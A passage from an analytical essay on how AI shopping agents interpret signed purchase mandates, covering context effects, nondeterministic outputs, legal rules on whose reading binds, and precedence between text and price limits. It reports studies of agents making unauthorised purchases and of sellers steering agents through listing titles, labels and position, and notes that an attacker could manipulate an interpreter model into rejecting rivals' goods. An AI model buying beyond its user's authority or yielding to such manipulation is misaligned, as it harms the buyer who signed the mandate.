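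An agent can also reword a task when it passes it on, as in the example of Yakung's scheme, and the changes can add up along a chain of agents. Suppose Ana's agent asks a second agent for "stylish red trainers, size 7", and the second asks a third for "popular red trainers". The second agent has dropped the size and replaced "stylish" with "popular".

The paraphrase experiments provide only indirect evidence about how often this happens. They probably understate the risk, because Shimizu and colleagues wrote their paraphrases to preserve the meaning, while an agent that delegates a task usually tries to make the instruction shorter or more specific. One could measure the effect on Ana's errand with the catalogue test, by asking the first agent in the chain which shoes her words allow and the last agent which shoes the instruction it received allows.

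### What surrounds the words

An agent receives the nine words of the shoe mandate along with a system prompt, which is a standing instruction from the company that runs the agent, and usually some combination of earlier messages, a user profile, a date, a location and a page of products. The signed record needn't contain any of this context. In the following example, Ana's agent handles the same mandate in two contexts.

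| | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed words | "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size" | "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size" |
| System prompt | Favour items that are in fashion | Favour the lowest price |
| Earlier conversation | Ana admired a friend's trainers | Ana said that bluish colours suit her |
| Profile | Women's size 7 | Women's size 7 |
| Shop | American | British |
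| Date and top listing | August, tomato-red trainers | September, raspberry-red loafers |
| Purchase | Tomato-red trainers in an American 7, for 120 dollars | Raspberry-red loafers in a British 7, for the equivalent of 65 dollars |

Both purchases can satisfy all the hard limits, so a merchant who checks the mandate would accept either.

The earlier conversation changes how the agent reads "cool". In context 2, it takes the word to mean a bluish shade and would reject the tomato-red trainers. The shop's country changes how the agent applies "my size". A British women's 7 is about two sizes larger than an American one, so at least one pair won't fit, and the agent has made a factual mistake. The system prompt and the order of the listings may only affect which of the allowed pairs the agent picks. If Ana complains, the merchant's evidence will be a valid signature over words that fit both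 purchases.

Experiments confirm that each kind of context can matter, although none combines them all like this. Shimizu and colleagues varied the user's standing instruction from buying only if certain to just buying the best match. For the most favourable product, the rate of automatic purchases rose from 34% to 97%. The effect of an instruction also depends on which model receives it. At the permissive end, the Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 still usually declined to buy when important product information was missing, while some smaller models almost never declined.

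In another test, they added a short card with rules derived from one participant's answers, such as asking first when an item is non-returnable. This reduced unauthorised purchases for all sixteen models. GPT-5-mini's rate fell from 74% to 20%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's from 87% to 48%. The researchers tested the card on the same cases they had derived the rules from, so the improvement shows that models respond to such context but doesn't show that a card will cover new situations. An agent with the card would read the same signed sentence differently from an agent without it, which matters to someone interpreting a mandate later.

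User profiles help only if the agent works out what they imply. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), shopping tasks come with details about the user, such as that he lives in Chicago, climbs before work, commutes by public transport and has a cat. Across seven models and 662 tasks, average accuracy was 51.8% when a request left at most one requirement implicit, 36.1% when it left two, and 27.2% when it left three or more. Asking is often the best way to deal with a missing requirement, and the models differed widely in how often they asked. GPT-5.4 asked an average of 3.8 questions per task, compared with 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6.

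Product listings are an unusual part of the context because the seller writes them and the shop arranges them. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* randomly assigned labels, ratings and positions to products and estimated how each affected purchases. The table shows the results for a product that a model would otherwise buy 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
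|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Position alone could have a large effect. Moving one product from the bottom right corner to a good place in the top row raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4 bought it about fivefold from 4.5%. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and only partly reduced the effect for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

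Sellers can exploit this without lying. The researchers had a second model rewrite the title of a desk pad using only its real features. The new title raised the desk pad's share of purchases by 21.8 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 5.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4, but had no statistically significant effect for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all products and models, three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect.

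Most of these effects are presumably on which shoe the agent chooses, since a shoe's position doesn't change its colour. A title, however, may also change how the agent reads the mandate. If a merchant renames a tomato-red pair "Cool Red Street Trainer", an agent that would have rejected it may decide that it fits. The catalogue test would reveal this if the agent judged the same shoes with the old title and then with the new one.

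### The same model and the same words

Even the same model can give different answers to the same question in the same context. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so identical input should produce identical output.

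In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) prepared 500 hard questions from real court cases, each giving the facts and both parties' arguments and asking who should win. They put each question repeatedly to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 at temperature zero. All three models sometimes favoured different parties when asked the same question again.

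In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the main cause to the way companies run models for many users at once. The explanation begins with rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a model with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is rounded away because it is so small next to 10²⁰. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. A language model performs a huge number of additions, and specialised chips split them into groups that run in parallel.

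To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The number of requests in the batch can change how the chip groups the additions, and therefore how it rounds them. A user can't see or control how many other people are using the service. The rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change the text. But if two possible tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can reverse their order. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so two answers to the same prompt can then diverge.

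Thinking Machines Lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The reversals in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study are more serious, because the two parties to a lawsuit can't both win.

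An agent that shops for Ana could show either kind of variation. It might choose between two equally suitable pairs of trainers, buying the crimson ones on a quiet morning and the scarlet ones on a busy evening. Or it might be almost evenly divided over whether "cool" refers to the shade, and accept the tomato-red pair in one run but reject it in the next. Asking the agent once after a complaint wouldn't show which had happened and might not reproduce the original answer, so anyone who wanted to know its reading would have to ask many times. If it accepted the tomato-red pair in 55 of 100 attempts, it would be more accurate to say that the agent had no settled reading of "cool" than to assign it one.

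Software can remove this source of variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, and all 1,000 answers were the same. This slowed the model. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of the method, instead of the usual 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted the approach.

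Consistent output would let the signer and the merchant reproduce an agent's decision, but it wouldn't make the decision right. An agent that consistently takes "cool" to mean bluish will misread Ana every time if she meant stylish. To reproduce the decision, the two sides would also need to match more than the model's name and settings. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics chips can alter answers. The problem is worst in models that reason at length before answering, because a small rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the reasoning.

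## Whose reading binds the signer, and as of when

Even if an agent reads a mandate the same way every time, other people may not have to accept that reading. Suppose Ana signs the shoe mandate and by "cool" means a bluish red. Her agent takes the word to mean stylish and buys tomato-red loafers for 120 dollars, and the merchant checks the price and the date before shipping them. Ana is abroad and opens the box after the refund period has ended. Who bears the loss depends on whose reading of "cool" counts.

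Ana could be bound by what she privately meant, what a reasonable reader would understand, what her agent understood, or what the merchant could check. Courts have considered all four, mostly in disputes about cargoes and bank payments. The cases below come mainly from English law and systems descended from it. Under French law, courts look first for the parties' common intention, then turn to a reasonable person's understanding if that intention can't be established.

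### What the signer privately meant

A mandate is meant to get Ana the shoes she wants, and she knows best what those are. If a reading other than hers binds her, she pays for something she didn't choose.

But this rule works badly if Ana changes her mind. If tomato red goes out of fashion in October, she may sincerely remember wanting a bluish shade all along, and the merchant can't test that memory. Courts have long been wary of such claims. Legal Guide's *Principal & Third Party* quotes Lord Macnaghten, who wrote in 1901 that "undisclosed intentions" shouldn't create civil obligations.

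A signature makes the private view even harder to defend. In the Divisional Court's *L'Estrange v. F. Graucob, Limited* (1934), a café owner had signed an order for a cigarette machine without reading it. The machine didn't work, but she lost because a clause in small print excluded every warranty. Lord Justice Scrutton held that, without fraud or misrepresentation, a signature binds the signer and "it is wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not". Four years later, in *Martin Cashin and others Vs. Peter J. Cashin* (1938), the Privy Council explained that a deed binds a signer who had ample opportunity to read it "because he has chosen to execute it", not because he understood it.

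These cases prevent Ana from arguing that she never read the words "cool red shoes", but they don't settle what the words mean, because the café owner's clause was clear once someone read it.

The exception for misrepresentation also gives her limited help. In 1951, the English Court of Appeal refused to let a dry cleaner rely on a signed form because its assistant had told the customer that the form covered only damage to beads and sequins, when it covered all damage. The misdescription in that case came from the business relying on the form, whereas a misleading summary of a mandate is more likely to come from the signer's own agent.

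*Gallie v Lee* is closer to that situation. A widow of 78 wanted to give her house to her nephew. The nephew's business associate, Lee, asked her to sign a document. She had broken her spectacles, so she asked him what it was. He told her it was the deed of gift to her nephew, but it transferred the house to Lee, who then mortgaged it to a building society. The House of Lords decided in 1970 that she couldn't disown the document against the building society, which had lent money in good faith. A merchant who knows nothing of an agent's misleading summary is in much the same position as the building society.

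### What a reasonable reader would understand

English courts ask what a document would mean to a reasonable person with the background knowledge available to both parties when they made the contract. Clarke and Kapnoullas, in *When is a Signed Document Contractual*, link Scrutton's rule to this objective view of contract. The main advantage of this view is that both sides can apply it before any money moves. Ana and the merchant can each ask how a reasonable person would understand her words.

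The test can't settle the meaning when two readings are equally reasonable. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), the buyers had agreed to take cotton arriving in Liverpool on the ship Peerless from Bombay. Two ships called Peerless sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyers said they had meant the October ship, but the seller's cotton was on the December one. The court ruled for the buyers. The judges gave no reasons, but the usual explanation is that each side had agreed to a different cargo, so arguably there was no agreement.

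"Cool" is ambiguous in the same way as "Peerless" if Ana means the shade, the merchant means the style, and nothing in the mandate favours either reading. A court would be slow to treat "red" the same way when the shoes are burgundy, because "red" is merely vague and a judge can decide whether it covers burgundy. If every vague word cancelled the agreement, almost no contract in ordinary language would be binding.

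With agents, the parties may also have different background knowledge. Ana's conversation with her agent may make the bluish reading obvious, but AP2 keeps that conversation from the merchant. A reasonable reader who has seen the whole conversation can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who has seen only the nine signed words. Since the contract test uses only the background that both parties had, the merchant can rely on how a reasonable reader would understand the nine words alone. The agent's provider has the conversation, so it can't claim to be unaware of that background.

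### What the agent understood

The strongest support for the agent's reading is *Ireland v. Livingston*, an 1872 House of Lords decision. Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, wrote to a firm in Mauritius to order 500 tons of sugar, saying that 50 tons more or less didn't matter if it helped the firm get a suitable ship. The firm could buy only about 400 tons at his price, and shipped that. Livingston refused the sugar because he had meant a single cargo of roughly 500 tons or nothing.

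The House of Lords held that Livingston had to take it. His letter could fairly bear both meanings, and the firm had acted on one of them in good faith. Lord Chelmsford reasoned that the misunderstanding was Livingston's "own fault", because he should have given a clear order. An agent acting at a distance needs this protection, because otherwise it would bear the risk of its client's careless wording.

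Later judges narrowed the rule. In 1955, Mr Justice Devlin held that an agent needs only a reasonable reading, even if another turns out to be better supported. But the Court of Appeal warned in 1983 that the agent must also act reasonably in relying on its reading. If the ambiguity is plain from the document and there is time, the agent may have to ask which meaning was intended, especially now that asking is easy.

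NatWest lost a case because it acted on a customer's ambiguous instruction without asking what he meant. The customer, Mr Cooper, had paid £135,040 for a bank draft worth €213,327, and its replacement lay forgotten in a branch for months. In July 2003, his solicitor sent a letter asking the bank to put "the full amount" in his account. By then the draft was worth £148,992. The bank cancelled it, credited the original £135,040 plus £2,500 for interest and goodwill, and kept the difference. Its staff had noticed that the letter was ambiguous and that their reading produced a profit. The judge held that the obvious course was to ask Mr Cooper what he wanted, and awarded him £11,452.

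Letting the agent's reading bind the signer works badly in this example. If the agent's provider earns a commission on tomato-red loafers, the provider has a motive to have the agent read "cool" as stylish. The agent could also ask Ana what she meant in seconds, whereas a letter from Mauritius to Liverpool took weeks, so the reason for protecting Livingston's agents has largely gone. Software also raises a problem the House of Lords did not face, because a model that accepts the loafers in one run and rejects them in the next has no single understanding for the rule to protect.

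### What the verifier could check

International trade has long relied on a rule that favours the party who checks. Under a letter of credit, a buyer's bank promises to pay the seller on receiving certain documents. The bank examines only the documents, not the goods, which makes payment quick and keeps the bank out of disputes about quality.

*Equitable Trust Company of New York v. Dawson Partners, Ltd* (1927) shows how strict such a check can be. English buyers of vanilla from Batavia, now Jakarta, wanted a quality certificate from "experts who are sworn brokers". The banks cabled the instruction in a code that used the same word for the singular and the plural. The bank in Batavia paid on a certificate from one expert, but the seller had shipped mostly rubbish. The House of Lords held that the buyers didn't have to reimburse the bank. Viscount Sumner wrote that there was no room for documents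 that are "almost the same, or which will do just as well".

Applied to mandates, the rule would make Ana responsible for any purchase that passes the merchant's checks. She can protect herself by writing better limits, and the merchant doesn't have to guess at her taste. But a blue garden hose for 150 dollars would satisfy the maximum price, the expiry date and the refund condition, and it would be absurd to say Ana ordered one. The merchant can read the words "red shoes" even though its code can't apply them. A fairer version of the rule would depend on what the merchant could have noticed from everything it received, which is close to the reasonable-reader test.

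The merchant's duty to investigate is a separate question. According to *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026), England's Court of Appeal recently confirmed that someone dealing with an agent must inquire only if they have reason to believe the agent lacks authority. The UK Supreme Court had already held in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) that a bank has no duty to inquire when the customer herself gives an unequivocal instruction, even if a fraudster deceived her into giving it.

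"Cool red shoes" is ambiguous, and AP2 lets the merchant call the user back to confirm. But the shoe mandate doesn't require Ana to confirm the final cart. A merchant could reasonably take that as a request not to be asked about loafers, though it wouldn't excuse shipping something that isn't a shoe, such as a hose.

Silence after the purchase may matter too. In the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), outsiders relied on a reasonable reading of a document setting out some agents' authority. The court held that if the principals hadn't objected within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that they had agreed. Ana might lose her claim this way if she ignores a confirmation for "tomato-red loafers" for weeks. But Mr Cooper waited eight months to complain in person, and the judge still refused to treat his silence as consent, partly because NatWest had presented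 him with a result it knew he was unlikely to want.

The letter-of-credit cases also suggest that the same reading need not apply between every pair of parties. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2016) held that when a bank authorises a second bank to examine the seller's documents, the second bank's acceptance binds the first, even if the documents were defective. The seller gets paid, and the first bank can pursue the second for its mistake. Similarly, the merchant could keep Ana's 120 dollars because the loafers fit the nine words it saw, and Ana could recover the money from the provider whose agent ignored what she had told it.

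### Doubt against the drafter

When other methods of interpretation leave a real doubt about an ambiguous term, a court chooses the reading that is worse for the party who wrote or supplied it. This rule is often called *contra proferentem*. That party could have prevented the doubt by writing more clearly, and may have left it there on purpose. European consumer law has a similar rule in a 1993 directive on unfair terms. If a written term that a business offers to a consumer is unclear, the reading most favourable to the consumer prevails.

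Ana's agent wrote "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". If a court treats the agent's words as hers, Ana is the drafter, and doubt about their meaning counts against her in a dispute with the merchant. The European rule probably doesn't help her, since the merchant didn't supply the term. But neither reason for holding doubt against the drafter fits Ana well, because she chose the words only by approving them and gained nothing from their vagueness.

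The merchant doesn't ordinarily write the signed text, but it may have contributed to it if its listings shaped the draft. A court could sensibly treat the dishonest merchant in the camera demonstration by Aviv and colleagues as one of the drafters, and resolve doubts about the text's meaning against it.

The rule works better between Ana and the provider of her agent, because the provider's software drafts the text and Ana is the customer. Authorship also matters in the Livingston line of cases. In *Kinnear v. Powell*, an 1893 New York dispute over the wording of a ship's charter, the court noted that the agents would have owed nothing if the ambiguous phrase had come from their client's letters of instruction, but it hadn't. Lord Chelmsford blamed Livingston for writing a bad letter, so a provider whose own software wrote the bad sentence can't fairly use that argument against the person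 who signed it.

### When the agent is software

All of these rules were developed for people and firms. A human agent can have an understanding, act in good faith and pay damages, but software can't pay damages, and it may not make sense to ask whether it acts in good faith.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations body for international trade law adopted in July 2024, avoids the question by treating an automated system as a tool without a will of its own (UNCITRAL, 2025). The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act the system's output is. If they don't, the output counts as the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose, which would normally be Ana. She can't disown it merely because it was unexpected. According to the accompanying guide, the person needn't know about each step the system takes, and the Model Law doesn't change the law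 of agency.

This makes the purchase Ana's act without deciding whether she can get out of it. An optional article deals with that. The other party can't rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

1. The person whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it.

Suppose Ana's agent buys three identical pairs of shoes in one size for 60 dollars each. She has a fair argument on both conditions of UNCITRAL's test, because she could hardly have expected the purchase and the merchant might well suspect a mistake. She has almost no argument about the tomato-red loafers, because someone who leaves "cool" to an agent can expect either common meaning, and the merchant has no sign that she wanted the other one. So UNCITRAL's test gives much the same results as asking how a reasonable reader with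 the merchant's information would understand the instruction.

The protection applies "unless otherwise agreed", so a shopping platform could try to remove it in its terms, within the limits of consumer law. It also doesn't settle who has to prove what. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish what a person intends or knows when a machine acts for them, but left the matter to judges. One suggestion was to look at how the person designed the system and the circumstances in which they set it running.

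Singapore's highest court had faced that problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a technical fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, one company's trading program sold ether for about 250 times the market price. The exchange's own software had placed the buyers' orders to automatically close the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money. The exchange reversed the trades, and the company sued. To decide whether the company had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority examined what its programmer knew and believed from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the extreme price as a fallback, not in the belief that others would trade at it by mistake, so the company won. One judge dissented, reasoning that any honest trader who saw those prices would have known at once that something was wrong.

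The majority's method depends on the program doing what its author wrote. Nobody at an AI company decided how its model would interpret "cool red shoes", so no programmer had a belief about the phrase for a court to examine. The dissenting judge's test still makes sense for a language model, because it depends on what an honest person would have thought on seeing the trade.

*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) reports that on 15 April 2025 members of the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body that drafts model legislation, adopted rules for AI assistants that shop or make contracts for consumers. Rodriguez de las Heras (2025), one of the lawyers who led the project, lists general principles for automated decisions. One covers whose decision it is, and another puts the risk on the "operator". If the provider of a shopping agent is its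 operator, Ana can claim from the provider, but if she becomes the operator by telling the agent to shop, the risk stays with her.

None of these texts binds anyone until a legislature enacts it or the parties write it into a contract, but that could happen fairly quickly. UNCITRAL's earlier model law on electronic commerce is in force in some form in over 100 jurisdictions, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, and the new Commonwealth text is meant to speed up adoption of that law's successors. The European Law Institute's *ELI UNCITRAL Model Contractual Terms on Digital Assistants* describes a joint project, scheduled to run until November 2026, to write standard terms that companies could use without waiting for a statute.

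### Meaning at signing and meaning later

The legal scholar Lawrence Solum coined the term **fixation thesis** for the view that a text's meaning is set when someone writes it and doesn't change afterwards. He applies it to the United States Constitution, which promises the states protection against "domestic violence". In the 1780s, this phrase meant riots and uprisings within a state. It now usually means violence in the home, but the clause still refers to riots and uprisings.

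The thesis covers only what the words communicate, and leaves open how far that should control what courts do. The facts the words refer to can still change after signing. If Ana's feet have grown since she signed, "my size" can still mean the size she wears when the agent buys.

People who favour a developing reading usually have in mind texts that last for generations and are hard to amend. In 2009 the International Court of Justice read an 1858 treaty this way. The treaty let Costa Rica use the San Juan river for "comercio", which Nicaragua argued had covered only trade in goods in 1858. The court held that the word now included carrying tourists, because countries that use such a general word in a treaty without an end date presumably expect its meaning to evolve. This ruling is compatible with Solum's view, since on the court's account the parties intended from the start that the word's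 meaning could change.

A two-week mandate to buy shoes doesn't need that flexibility, and the reasonable-reader test already considers what the parties knew when they made the contract. Fixing the meaning at signing also protects the signer, because nobody can later expand the permission by reading the words more generously.

Commercial contracts make the same choice explicit when they cite an outside standard. A dated reference means only the edition it names, while an undated reference, or one that adds "as amended", means the newest version. International standards bodies use this distinction in their own documents. US federal regulations can incorporate only a specific edition, so that a private body can't change the law by revising its standard.

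In the Singapore case about letters of credit, the banks had adopted UCP 600, a numbered edition of the international rules for such payments. The judges still used decisions about earlier editions, but only where the old wording was similar. Citing a fixed edition lets the parties know which text will apply, but that text may become obsolete. Citing the rules "as amended" keeps the text current, but it lets someone outside the contract change what the parties owe each other. UNCITRAL's Model Law allows contract terms that draw on changing information, but the ordinary rules against terms that are too uncertain or unfair still apply.

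### A new model between signing and purchase

Now suppose that Ana signs on 1 September, after telling her agent that bluish reds suit her. The model running at the time takes "cool" to mean bluish. On 8 September, the provider replaces it with a successor. Earlier experiments found that a successor can handle the same instruction differently. On 12 September, the new model takes "cool" to mean stylish and buys the tomato-red loafers.

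| Reading that binds | Date that matters | Are the loafers within the mandate? |
|---|---|---|
| What Ana privately meant | 1 September | No, if people believe her |
| What a reasonable reader with the nine words would understand | 1 September | Probably, since both senses are common |
| What the agent understood | 1 or 12 September, depending on which model counts | No under the old model, yes under the new one |
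| What the merchant could check | 12 September | Yes |

The upgrade is comparable to a new edition of a standard only if the mandate adopts the model's reading, and the shoe mandate doesn't mention a model. The successor is therefore a new reader of an old text, like an employee who takes over a colleague's half-finished order. Under the fixation thesis, the words mean on 12 September what they meant on 1 September, so the upgrade can't make the purchase right or wrong. The merchant can probably keep the money. The provider is in a weaker position because it had Ana's remark about bluish reds and switched to a model that didn't take it into account.

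The result changes if the mandate says that the provider's shopping model decides what counts as cool. If the clause gives no version number, it works like a reference "as amended", and Ana has accepted the successor's reading and the risk that it differs. If the clause names the model that was running on 1 September, it works like a dated reference. The successor then has no authority to interpret the word, and the provider should have kept the old model available or gone back to Ana.

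UNCITRAL's optional article complicates this because its test depends on what Ana could reasonably expect at the time of the purchase, not when she signed. If the provider told its users on 8 September that the new model interprets requests more loosely, the loafers are harder to call unexpected, even though the meaning of the signed words didn't change. The merchant usually doesn't know which model placed the order, so it would rarely have reason to know that an upgrade had surprised Ana.

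Parties who adopt a standard "as amended" can at least buy the new edition and compare it with the old one. A new model comes with no list of the words it interprets differently, so Ana would be agreeing to amendments that even the provider can discover only by testing. A dated reference fixes the model, but that model may no longer be available when a dispute begins. A library can keep an old edition of a standard for a century, but running an old model requires its files and suitable hardware, and the provider may have withdrawn it.

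## Which part governs when the limits and the purpose conflict

Ana's words can favour one result and the hard limits another, even after it is settled whose reading of her words counts and as of when. A **precedence rule** determines which part of a document prevails in such a conflict. The payment protocols mostly avoid needing one by enforcing only the limits, but anyone who decides a dispute, or programs an agent to give weight to the text, needs such a rule.

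### Three kinds of conflict

A purchase can stay within the limits and still defeat the purpose, as the 150-dollar blue garden hose would. It is unclear whether the tomato-red loafers present a conflict, because that depends on what "cool" means.

Sometimes the agent can achieve the purpose only by breaking a limit. If the only cool red shoes in Ana's size cost 210 dollars, the agent has to overspend or buy nothing.

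The text and a field can also state different amounts. Suppose Ana's text ends with "for no more than 200 dollars". AP2 0.2 records a payment limit in minor units, which for dollars are cents, so the field should contain 20000. If it contained 200000, it would mean 2,000 dollars. A typing error could cause this, but so could a program that used the Kuwaiti dinar's multiplier for dollars, because the dinar divides into 1,000 smaller units instead of 100.

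Both ways of writing amounts are in use, sometimes in one transaction. In AP2's sample purchase, the merchant's checkout prices a pair of shoes at 199.0, while the payment record for the same pair contains 19900. Docs.rs' *adk-payments 1.0.0* documents a library for AP2 that builds an amount from a decimal number in whole currency units, such as dollars. A developer who moves such an amount into a version 0.2 mandate has to multiply it by 100. Forgetting this turns Ana's limit into 2 dollars, and doing it twice turns it into 20,000. Somebody will soon notice the 2-dollar limit because it blocks every pair of shoes, but the 20,000-dollar limit blocks so little that it may go unnoticed until the agent buys something expensive.

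### How hard limits combine

Conflicts between two hard limits don't need a precedence rule, because a purchase has to pass all of them. If *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on are the sets of purchases that pass each limit, the agent may choose from

*L* = *L*₁ ∩ *L*₂ ∩ … ∩ *L*ₙ,

where ∩ keeps only what the sets have in common. Adding a limit can shrink *L* but never enlarge it. If two limits contradict each other, such as a minimum of 250 dollars and a maximum of 200, *L* is empty and the agent can't buy anything. Ana goes without shoes but doesn't lose any money.

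Douglas Borthwick and Michael Msebenzi defend this approach at length in an August 2026 draft extension to Mastercard's format. They add conditions about the outside world, such as whether a stock exchange is open or a wallet still holds enough money. Every condition must pass, and none can override another. The verifier has to check all the conditions even after one has failed, and list each failure separately, so that there is a complete record if the parties later disagree.

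Borthwick and Msebenzi argue that the conditions are independent, so an open exchange can't make up for an empty wallet. They also point out that their definition admits only conditions whose failure blocks the transaction, so all must pass. This second argument adds little because it restates a choice they made in the definition. The argument from independence is better, and it seems to extend to purpose text, since a pair of shoes can be red and still cost too much.

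But people trade price against fit. Ana might happily pay 210 dollars for exactly the right pair and resent paying 195 for one that barely qualifies. A system that requires every part to pass cannot allow for that trade-off.

### Three precedence rules

The interpreter may be sure that the text allows some purchases, sure that it rules out others, and undecided about the rest. Let *P* be the purchases it takes the text to allow, which is its reading, and *N* the purchases it takes the text to rule out. A pair of white trainers with red soles may belong to neither. Three possible rules are:

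- **Limits alone decide.** The agent may make any purchase in *L*.
- **Both parts must allow it.** The agent may make any purchase in *L* ∩ *P*.
- **The text may only narrow the limits.** The agent may make any purchase in *L* \ *N*, which is everything in *L* except what the text rules out.

*P* and *N* don't overlap, so

*L* ∩ *P* ⊆ *L* \ *N* ⊆ *L*,

where ⊆ means that one set lies within another. Requiring both parts is therefore the strictest rule, and relying on the limits alone is the loosest. If the interpreter is never undecided, requiring both parts has the same results as letting the text narrow the limits. The difference is clearest when the description is blank. A blank text doesn't positively allow anything, so the agent can't buy anything if both parts must allow it. It doesn't rule anything out either, so the narrowing rule leaves the agent free to buy whatever the limits permit.

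| Proposed purchase | Limits alone decide | Both parts must allow it | Text may only narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue garden hose, 150 dollars | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Tomato-red loafers, 120 dollars | Allowed | **Depends on the interpreter** | **Depends on the interpreter** |
| White trainers with red soles, 120 dollars, interpreter undecided | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| The only suitable pair, 210 dollars | Refused | Refused | Refused |
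| Suitable pair, 900 dollars (text: 200 dollars, field: 200000) | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Suitable pair, 120 dollars (text: 200 dollars, field: 2000) | Refused | Refused | Refused |

If the limits alone decide, no result depends on an interpreter. Under the other two rules, the result for the loafers depends on how the interpreter understands "cool". The result for the white trainers could change too, since another interpreter might have a firm opinion about them. Refusing the hose and the 900-dollar pair also requires somebody to read the text, but any competent reader would refuse them. The limit decides the results for the 210-dollar pair and the pair blocked by a 20-dollar field before anyone reads the text.

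Neither of the rules that use the text can authorise a purchase outside *L*, which limits the damage if the interpreter is a model that an attacker has manipulated. Even if the attacker gets the model to accept everything, Ana is no worse off than under the limits alone. But an attacker could still profit from refusals. For example, a seller could manipulate the model into rejecting every rival's shoes as the wrong red, leaving its own 199-dollar pair as the only one that passes.

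None of the three rules lets the agent buy Ana the 210-dollar shoes. A friend running the errand might pay the extra 10 dollars, expecting Ana to be grateful. A rule that let the text widen the limits would give the agent the same freedom, but whoever controlled the interpreter could then spend any amount.

### Words over numbers, and numbers over names

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that US states enact with small variations, has a precedence rule for cheques and similar instruments that state an amount twice. In the Massachusetts version, *Section 3-114*, typewritten terms prevail over printed ones, handwritten terms prevail over both, and "words prevail over numbers".

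The rule is based on the idea that people are less likely to make a drafting error in words than in figures. Adams Drafting's *MSCD5 Using Words or Digits to Express Numbers* (2025) describes a licence agreement that gave a company "fifteen (30) days" to fix a default. In 2019 a Delaware court held, for that reason, that the word controlled. For example, one extra zero turns 200 into 2,000, but a drafter would have to write the wrong word to turn "two hundred" into "two thousand".

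Courts apply this rule even when the result is harsh. In *Charles R. Tips Family Trust v. PB Commercial LLC* (Texas Court of Appeals, 2015), the loan documents gave the amount as "one million seven thousand" dollars, followed by $1,700,000.00 in figures. Somebody had apparently left out the word "hundred". The court held that the loan was for $1,007,000, which was $693,000 less than the figures. It refused to consider evidence that the borrowers had received the full $1.7 million, and it found no exception for large discrepancies. It cited an earlier case in which a cheque written for both "8,000.00" and "Eight dollars" resulted in payment of eight dollars.

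Kenneth Adams, who writes about contract drafting, accepts the preference for words but criticises the refusal to look at the evidence. In Adams Drafting's *The Texas Court of Appeals on Words-and-Digits Inconsistency*, he argues that a precedence rule resolves an ambiguity but doesn't mean the ambiguity never existed. His criticism seems right, because the rule is a guess about which of two statements is wrong, and a record of the money actually lent is better evidence.

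The table applies the cheque rule to Ana's mandate when the text and the field conflict. The last three columns show her resulting maximum in dollars.

| Text | Field | Limits alone decide | Text may only narrow | Words prevail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 dollars | 200000 (2,000 dollars) | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 200 dollars | 2000 (20 dollars) | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| 2,000 dollars | 20000 (200 dollars) | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |

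If the text can only narrow the limits, the lower amount always applies, whichever part contains the mistake. The cheque rule lets Ana's agent buy the shoes when the field is too low, but it multiplies her exposure by ten when the text is wrong. A language model may have written both the text and the field, so the claim that words are more reliable than figures would need new evidence. The studies described earlier don't compare models' errors in words with their errors in figures.

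Under the Uniform Commercial Code's rule for bank transfers, if the name and account number in a payment order belong to different people, a receiving bank that doesn't know of the conflict may rely on the number (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Misdescription of Beneficiary*). The official comment, printed in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (1995), explains that machines process a very large percentage of payment orders by account number, without a person reading the name. If banks had to compare the name and number, they would lose much of the benefit of automation.

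The bank loses this protection if it knows about the conflict. A business that sent the order can generally refuse to pay for a misdirected transfer unless someone warned it that the number might prevail over the name.

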